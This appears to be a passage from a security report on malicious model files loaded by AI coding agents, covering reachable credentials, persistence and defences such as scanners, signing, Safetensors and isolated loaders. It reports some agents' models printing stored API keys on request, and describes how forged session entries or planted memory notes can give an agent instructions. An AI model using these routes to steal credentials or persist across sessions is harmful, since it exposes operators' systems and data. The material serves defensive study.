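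Loading a file in a separate process does not help much if that process runs under the same account. With all three agents, Li and colleagues found that one process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the model in each agent to read such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code, but masked it every time in Gemini CLI. Because the model did the masking, it would not protect the secret from a payload that read the same variables itself.

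Some agents have limits that would apply to a payload. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has safety controls that limit only cost and the number of steps, while Codex has an operating-system sandbox for three platforms. Such a sandbox restricts a payload only if the payload runs inside it. If the sandbox encloses only the commands that the agent runs, it would restrict a payload in a model file that one of those commands loads, but not a payload in saved state that the agent's own process loads.

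### Calculating what a payload can reach

The first process is often just the start, because a payload may find credentials there that open other systems, and those systems may contain more credentials. Operators can work out the full extent in advance:

1. List everything the loading process can use: files, credentials, network routes and systems. Call this list *R₀*.
2. Add everything that the items on the list open. Some things need several items together, such as a password and a route to the server that accepts it.
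3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, *Rₙ₊₁* = *Rₙ* ∪ {*b* : some set of items in *Rₙ* is enough to open *b*}. The calculation ends when *Rₙ₊₁* = *Rₙ*, which must happen because each round can only add items and an organisation has a limited number of them. Because no round removes items, the order in which an attacker finds them doesn't change the final list.

In this invented example, the same malicious model file runs both in an isolated loader with no secrets or network access and in an agent process that holds a source code token, a cloud key and a mailbox token.

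| Round | Isolated loader | Agent process |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The model file and an output folder (2) | A project folder, a folder with the agent's memory and settings, and three credentials (5) |
| 1 | Nothing new | 12 code repositories, 4 cloud storage areas and 1 mailbox (17) |
| 2 | | A deployment key in one repository, a database password in a cloud backup, and an invoicing account whose password the mailbox can reset (3) |
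| 3 | | 3 production servers and the customer database (4) |
| 4 | | Nothing new, since the servers hold only the database password |
| Total | 2 | 29 |

The same payload can reach 2 items in one case and 29 in the other. A count of the three credentials would not have shown this difference, because none of them was for the production servers or the customer database.

In the same calculation, removing the cloud key alone lowers the total only to 24, and the payload can still reach the customer database because the production servers hold the same password. Removing the source-code token alone lowers it to 12, but the payload can still reach the database through the cloud backup. The operator has to remove both to protect the database, which leaves five items. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the underlying point that nobody can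 misuse a credential the agent never received, however capable the agent or attacker is.

The isolated loader's low total depends on the format of its output and how the agent opens it. Suppose the loader saved the model as another pickle and the agent opened that file with an unrestricted loader. A payload could then put a copy of itself in the output folder and run in the agent process too, which would raise the total to 31.

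Some items on the list would cause more harm than others if compromised, so counting them does not measure the damage. The customer database probably matters more than all twelve repositories, and permission to change a system is more dangerous than permission to read it. The list can also omit access that the operator doesn't know about. At Hugging Face, a configuration error had given one connector's account administrator rights, which an inventory based on the account's intended permissions would have missed. The list can also overstate the damage, because a real attacker may not find every link before someone notices or a credential expires.

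Blocking a network route gives less protection if a credential works from anywhere, because a payload can send the credential out and the attacker can use it from another machine. The fake Llama payload sent the keys it found to Hugging Face, and an attacker can use a key stolen this way until someone replaces it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change or that several agents share. A shared key makes cleanup harder because replacing it interrupts every agent that uses it.

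### What survives a restart

Restarting a program ends any code that runs only in its memory. But an agent reads many files when it starts, and a payload that can write to those files can affect the next session.

Li and colleagues tested several of these files. In all three coding agents, text that the agent wrote to its memory file went into the model's input at the start of the next session. A note in the user's general memory file went into the model's input in every project. Deleting the file did not fully remove the note, because the note's text remained in the record of the earlier session.

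The researchers also added a forged entry to saved sessions. In all eight runs with each agent, the software loaded the entry as if the user had written it. Someone who can edit a saved session can therefore give the model instructions without hiding them in a web page or an email. Li and colleagues did not consider this an exploit on its own, since it requires write access to the user's files. A load-time payload running under that user's account would normally have that access.

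A planted note does nothing until the model reads it, so it starts an output-stage attack, and a reviewer might still catch the resulting tool call. If the payload instead changes a tool or a startup command, its code can run again before the model writes anything. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that the program that loads a skill might unpickle data inside it, or run the skill's setup code before checking permissions.

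It is less certain how easily a payload could persist through settings. Li and colleagues found that each agent could edit its own settings file in the least restrictive mode, but they did not test whether the changes took effect. A scheduled task in Claude Code was still there when they resumed a session, though it did not run in their non-interactive setup. They tested one model in containers, and later versions of the agents may behave differently.

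Cleaning up therefore takes more than deleting the malicious model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that replacing a model leaves a malicious skill in place, and that restoring a backup can bring the compromise back if the agent's credentials also allowed changes to the backup. Researchers have also done little to measure how well defences handle persistent attacks. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that build up across sessions or stay dormant until something triggers them.

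### How many agents have more access than they need?

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) includes identity and privilege abuse among its top ten risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this entry as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they inherited. A load-time payload can exploit the same inherited access even if the agent makes no mistake. The list reflects expert judgement and doesn't estimate how many agents have excessive access.

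*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) states that most current agents receive all of a tool's permissions, such as write access to the whole file system, but gives no figure for how many do. The available measurements cover narrower questions.

The largest study, *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected skills from public marketplaces and tested whether they did anything that the user's request didn't allow or the task didn't need. It confirmed such behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6 percent. One skill, which was supposed to graph the user's working hours, also collected their command history and network settings to send elsewhere. The figure combines malicious skills with careless ones, and it gives a rarely used skill the same weight as a popular one. It also counts only skills that misused their access. Many of the other 90 percent may have had the same access,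 which a payload in the same process could use.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study that tested 11 models in 544 scenarios. Six of the models chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. An operator who sets an agent's permissions based on the tools it uses could therefore grant more than it needs.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) compared what a computer makes available with what desktop tasks need. An unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files. The tasks used about a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

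Together, these studies show that excess access is common in several parts of agent systems. None reports the share of deployed agents that hold credentials they don't need, which would matter most for estimating the damage from a load-time payload.

### Laptops and build servers can be just as exposed

In the study by Huang and colleagues, people doing the same desktop tasks also needed only a small part of the machine. The unused access came with the computer, whether a person or an agent was operating it. The researchers note that a desktop commonly contains browser cookies, keys for remote servers, API tokens, private repositories and access to internal services. A developer who opens a malicious model on such a machine exposes all of these, even without using an agent.

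Build servers, which test and publish software automatically, have the same problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites a finding that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. That is far higher than any figure for agents, although the studies measured different things. One cause, according to *Granite* (2025), which examines GitHub workflows, is that every step in a job gets all the job's permissions. *Granite* therefore counts a job as over-privileged if any step would get a permission that only another step needs. Loading an artifact inside an agent creates much the same problem, because the code that reads the file gets access intended for the agent's other work.

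Zhang and colleagues describe many flaws in agents as ordinary software faults made worse by the agents' authority. This describes load-time compromise well, but it would also fit a build server with production credentials, so high privileges alone do not set agents apart.

A build server usually follows steps that someone wrote in advance, while an agent can choose a new file to load because of something it has just read, such as a recommendation on a web page. An attacker can therefore influence what a privileged process loads. An agent also has to work while nobody is present, so its credentials usually can't require a person to type a password or touch a security key. On a laptop, that requirement may keep a payload out of some accounts.

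Agents do more varied work than ordinary build scripts, so a fixed set of permissions that covers every task an agent might receive will usually be too broad for the current one. A separate loader avoids this problem because it needs only enough access to read a file. An agent's saved notes can also become instructions in a later session, and ordinary build scripts have no equivalent.

Agents should be easier to restrict than people in one respect. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies have long given employees permissions by job role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out suitable permissions before the agent starts. This would help against a load-time payload only if the unnecessary credentials were absent from the process, because telling the agent not to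 use them would not stop the payload.

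## Controls that act before or during loading

Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what a payload can reach, but operators can also act earlier, on the file itself. The table lists the main controls in the order they act.

| Control | When it acts | Would have helped with | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | At download | The Mir2k template, which the attacker changed days after the first upload | The fake Llama model, which was malicious from the start |
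| Signature | After download | A copy that someone altered after the publisher signed it | A malicious file signed by its own publisher |
| Model scanner | Before loading | Most known malicious pickles | The two Skops test files |
| Data-only format | When software reads the weights | Sleepy Pickle | The transformers flaw that needed one line of configuration |
| Restricted loader | While the loader rebuilds objects | The fake Llama model's pickle files | The Python files beside them |
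| Isolated process | While a payload runs | The theft of keys from a process's environment | Changes to the model's weights |

### Fixed versions

A publisher can change a repository on a model hub at any time, and software that requests a model by name normally gets the latest version. A user can instead pin the model, which means requesting one exact revision. If an attacker later changes the repository, the user still gets the files from the pinned revision.

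Pinning also helps when an attacker takes over a respected account, because someone who had pinned an earlier revision would not receive a malicious one uploaded later. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker could upload a malicious version to a widely used repository, and people would load it because of the repository's reputation, download count or verified badge. On Hugging Face, the badge confirms an organisation's identity and doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models.

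How much protection a pin gives depends on how well someone checked the revision before choosing it. A repository's Python may also download more code when it runs, and the pin does not control which version of that code is downloaded. Siddiq and colleagues examined the custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with Bandit, a tool that looks for risky patterns in Python. Bandit flagged 4,415 places where the code appeared to download other code without checking its integrity.

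The main drawback of pinning is maintenance, because users who pin a model miss later fixes as well as any later attacks until someone approves a newer revision. An agent that finds a model during a task has no approved revision to request, so pinning helps in that case only if the operator restricts the agent to a list of approved files.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard in which one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. It works like this:

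1. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key.
3. The user decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

The software accepts a model if the signature on its manifest is valid and the hash of every file matches the one listed. This test doesn't check what a file does when software opens it, so a valid signature is evidence of a model's origin but not of its safety. The publisher of the fake Llama model, for example, could have given it a valid signature.

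*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signed statement about a model as a claim by its signer, whom users can stop trusting if the claim proves false. It also advises checking the signature again just before loading, and notes that an organisation can set further rules, such as refusing all pickle files regardless of who signed them.

Signatures let users detect whether a compromised hub has altered a signed model. They also help if an attacker steals a publisher's hub password but not the signing key.

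But a signature often covers only part of what the software will load. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights or packaged programs but leave out templates and other metadata, which people often change later. Signing everything and checking it when the model runs would prevent the paper's template attack, but this practice is rare on open hubs. Converting a model to GGUF also creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover, so a user may have only the converter's signature to check.

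*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual.

An operator could have an agent's software sign the state it saves. This would expose a forged checkpoint like the one in Porat's LangGraph attack, because the software never saved it. Signing would not have helped with CVE-2025-64439, where the application saved the attacker's data and so would have signed it.

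### Scanners that look for dangerous functions

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them and compare the functions it imports with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. This takes a fraction of a second. But a function's name doesn't show what the file does with it, so these scanners raise many false alarms.

*DITTO* reports that PickleScan, the pickle scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1 percent. The sample included 21 models that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe", which made false alarms more likely. PickleScan flagged 22.8 percent of the other 685.

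### How DITTO judges a file

DITTO tries to determine what a pickle would do with each function. It scans a file in four stages:

1. It calls the framework's normal loading function, which finds the pickle inside the model file. DITTO takes over before Python's pickle machine starts.
2. It simulates the pickle machine. Routine instructions work as usual, but DITTO does not carry out sensitive imports, calls or changes. It puts a placeholder on the stack that records what would have happened.
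3. It discards routine steps, keeping the sensitive operations and the steps that led to them.
4. A language model reads what remains, judges whether each operation is a normal part of rebuilding a model, and explains its verdict.

For the harmless pickle shown earlier, the simulated stack would hold a placeholder for `print`, then a placeholder for the result of calling `print` with the text. Nothing would appear on the screen. The language model would have to decide whether there is a good reason for a model file to print a message.

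Context helps most with functions that both attacks and ordinary models use. In a YOLO11 image-recognition model, for example, `getattr` fetches the method that runs one part of the model. Three existing scanners flagged the file because it imported `getattr`, but DITTO classified this use as harmless.

The third stage reduced the text the language model had to read by 88.9 percent on average. It also improved accuracy, as false alarms rose from 7 to 50 when the researchers removed it.

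They compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The F1 score in the table combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect scanner would score 1:

F1 = 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of malicious files caught, *FP* the number of harmless files flagged, and *FN* the number of malicious files missed.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
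|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |

ModelScan had the best F1 score of the existing scanners, but it failed to scan a fifth of the files, and the score excludes them. Fickling permits so few functions by default that it flagged nearly everything.

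DITTO's result is impressive, although the same researchers built the scanner and the benchmark. The scanner missed none of the 92 files, but its true miss rate could still be around 3 percent, even if future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. It normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real harm, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. Prompt injection is also a risk because the language model reads text from the file, and the researchers have done only preliminary tests of this. The extra four seconds seem acceptable for a model that takes minutes to download, but DITTO examines only pickle, not the Python files in a repository.

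### Watching what a model does

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which runs a model and watches its behaviour. It loads the model in a separate process with limited resources, records the system calls, and works out which of them the model caused. The record would be hard to interpret without that last step, because a single `torch.load` call can produce thousands of system calls. ModelShield then looks for 195 patterns, such as reading a private key and sending data to an outside address.

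Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, often just printing a message, and nine needed packages or an operating system that the test machine lacked. A file that only prints a message counts as a miss if the operator wants to detect any unexpected code, but not if the operator wants to detect only harmful actions.

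PickleScan missed only five of the same malicious files. It flagged 16 of the 252 harmless models, or 6.3 percent, compared with 25.1 percent in *DITTO*'s sample. A scanner's false-alarm rate depends on which models are in the test, so operators should measure it on the kinds of models they use.

ModelShield also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Four existing scanners each caught between 29 and 93 percent of them. One malicious model, which gave its attacker a remote command line, had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. The comparison includes only malicious models that ModelShield found, so it doesn't show how many ModelShield missed.

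A ModelShield scan takes a median of 12.3 seconds. The scan runs the payload, so the scanning machine must not contain anything worth stealing.

### Reviewing a scanner's report

A person can read a scanner's report before anything loads the file, but whether this is practical depends on the number of false alarms. The 41 malicious models were among 105,000 that Ali and Case scanned on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. At that rate, a scanner that flags 25.1 percent of harmless files would give a reviewer about 650 false alarms for each malicious model, while one that flags 0.7 percent would give about 18. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different sets of models, but few people would read 650 reports carefully to find one attack.

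The reports also differ in how much they help a reviewer. PickleScan and ModelScan may report only that a file imports a dangerous function, so the reviewer has to find out why. DITTO's report shows how the file uses the function and includes the language model's reasoning. In 7 of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, that reasoning described harmless behaviour but the verdict was still "likely malicious", so a reviewer who read the reasoning could have corrected the verdict. In the other 13, the language model had too little information for a confident verdict, and a reviewer would probably have needed to inspect the file.

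Reviewers who see only flagged files won't notice what a scanner missed or couldn't read. Operators should therefore refuse files the scanner doesn't support, such as Skops files, or send them to a human reviewer.

### Formats that store only numbers

An operator can avoid most of this work by requiring weights to be in a format that stores only data, such as Safetensors. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support its reputation for safety. In April 2026, Safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation. Its maintainers, quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), described the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default".

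Safetensors protects only the reading of the weights. Software also reads a configuration, a tokenizer, usually a chat template, and sometimes Python code, each with its own loader. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, has Safetensors weights but also includes custom Python. In their example, Siddiq and colleagues load it with `trust_remote_code=True`. They found custom model-loading code in about 45,000 repositories across the five hubs they studied.

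A pickle file may also accompany the Safetensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that some publishers of adapted versions of recent language models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, had added a pickle of their training settings. Operators should therefore make their software reject pickle files altogether, because software that only prefers Safetensors might still open the pickle.

The *Security Policy* released with PyTorch 2.6.0 says that Safetensors gives the most safety but is "the most restricted in what it supports". Safetensors stores tensors, so it can't hold the custom objects in some older models or the messages and dates in an agent's saved state. Converting an old pickle model also requires loading the pickle once, with all the usual risks.

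### Deriving a loader's rules from library code

PyTorch's weights-only loader uses a single default allowlist, so at least one model failed to load in 15.4 percent of the repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Their tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library.

A model that a library saved should need only the parts of that library which describe such a model. PickleBall can therefore work out the rules from the library's source code, without looking at the untrusted file:

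1. Start with the class of model that the user expects, such as Flair's class for labelling words in a text.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, allow the function it returns, and add the types of that function's arguments to a queue.
3. Otherwise, allow the class itself, and add its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each class in the queue until it is empty.

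The result is a list of names that a pickle may import and a list of functions it may call. For Flair, the lists contained 1,186 imports and 62 calls. PickleBall's replacement for the pickle machine enforces both. If a file tries to import a name that isn't on the list, the loader supplies an inert stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains unneeded information left over from training.

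PickleBall correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8 percent), compared with 157 (62.3 percent) for the weights-only loader. The improvement was greatest for libraries with their own classes, such as Flair, where PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models and the weights-only loader loaded none. Both tools blocked all 84 files in the malicious set, though Ali and Case later found that one contained no payload.

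Most of PickleBall's failures were in two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library, where the names in the model files didn't consistently match those in the source code. PickleBall loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, but 182 of the other 189 (96 percent).

Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library needs a new policy only when its code changes. Enforcing the policy made loading 2.6 percent slower on average than with the version of pickle written in Python. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so the slowdown in practice could be larger.

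PickleBall also required manual edits to the source code of five of the 16 libraries, because the analysis tool couldn't parse some newer Python features or type descriptions in comments. Like any restricted loader, PickleBall can't rule out an attack that misuses permitted functions.

### Flaws in the weights-only loader

Restricted loaders can also contain bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*.

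Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. It came out 79 days before the CVE record, so users who updated promptly had the fix before the flaw became public.

The next flaw was CVE-2026-24747, the memory-corruption bug mentioned earlier. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not properly check some pickle instructions or the stated size of stored data. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Someone who installed the 2.6.0 package could have the fix for the first flaw but not the second.

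*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported malicious files that passed both model scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader. However, *DITTO* later stated that nobody had found a way to exploit the loader's permitted functions.

PyTorch's security policy describes the weights-only loader as "secure to our knowledge" but as having a "significantly larger surface of attack" than Safetensors. The loader still blocks the common attacks and takes no effort to leave on, so these flaws are a reason to keep PyTorch up to date and add other protection.

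### Loading in an isolated process

Isolation limits what a payload can do if it runs. PyTorch recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. A container is not enough if it holds secrets, as the containers running Hugging Face's dataset workers did.

An operator could isolate the loading of a pickle model like this:

1. One process downloads the file and checks its revision, signature and scan result without loading it.
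2. A second process starts under a separate account, with no secrets, no network access, and permission to read only that file and write to one output folder.
3. The second process loads the model and saves its weights as Safetensors.
4. The operator's software shuts down the second process, and the agent opens only the Safetensors file, using model code it already trusts.

In this arrangement, the fake Llama payload would have found no keys in its environment and could not have sent anything out, even to Hugging Face. The first process downloads the model, so the loader doesn't need a connection to the hub.

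A payload could still change the weights before the isolated process saves them, as Sleepy Pickle would, and the agent would then load a tampered model. A payload could also escape through a flaw in the sandbox, which is less likely with a well-maintained virtual machine than with a container that shares the host's operating system.

Remote code is harder to isolate because it may be needed every time the model runs. The operator would have to keep the whole model in the isolated process and let it exchange only text with the agent. None of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied offers comprehensive sandboxing for such code, so users have to arrange it themselves. For saved agent state, a restricted loader such as LangGraph's strict mode is more practical than isolation, because the agent needs the rebuilt objects in its own process.

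Isolation also takes work to set up. Ali and Case found that many models don't list the packages they need, and that building a separate environment for each would take too much time and storage. They instead used five ready-made environments, which covered 99.8 percent of the models in their public scan. But five of the malicious test files didn't run until the researchers installed missing packages. A legitimate model with unusual requirements would fail the same way, and its user might be tempted to load it outside the sandbox.
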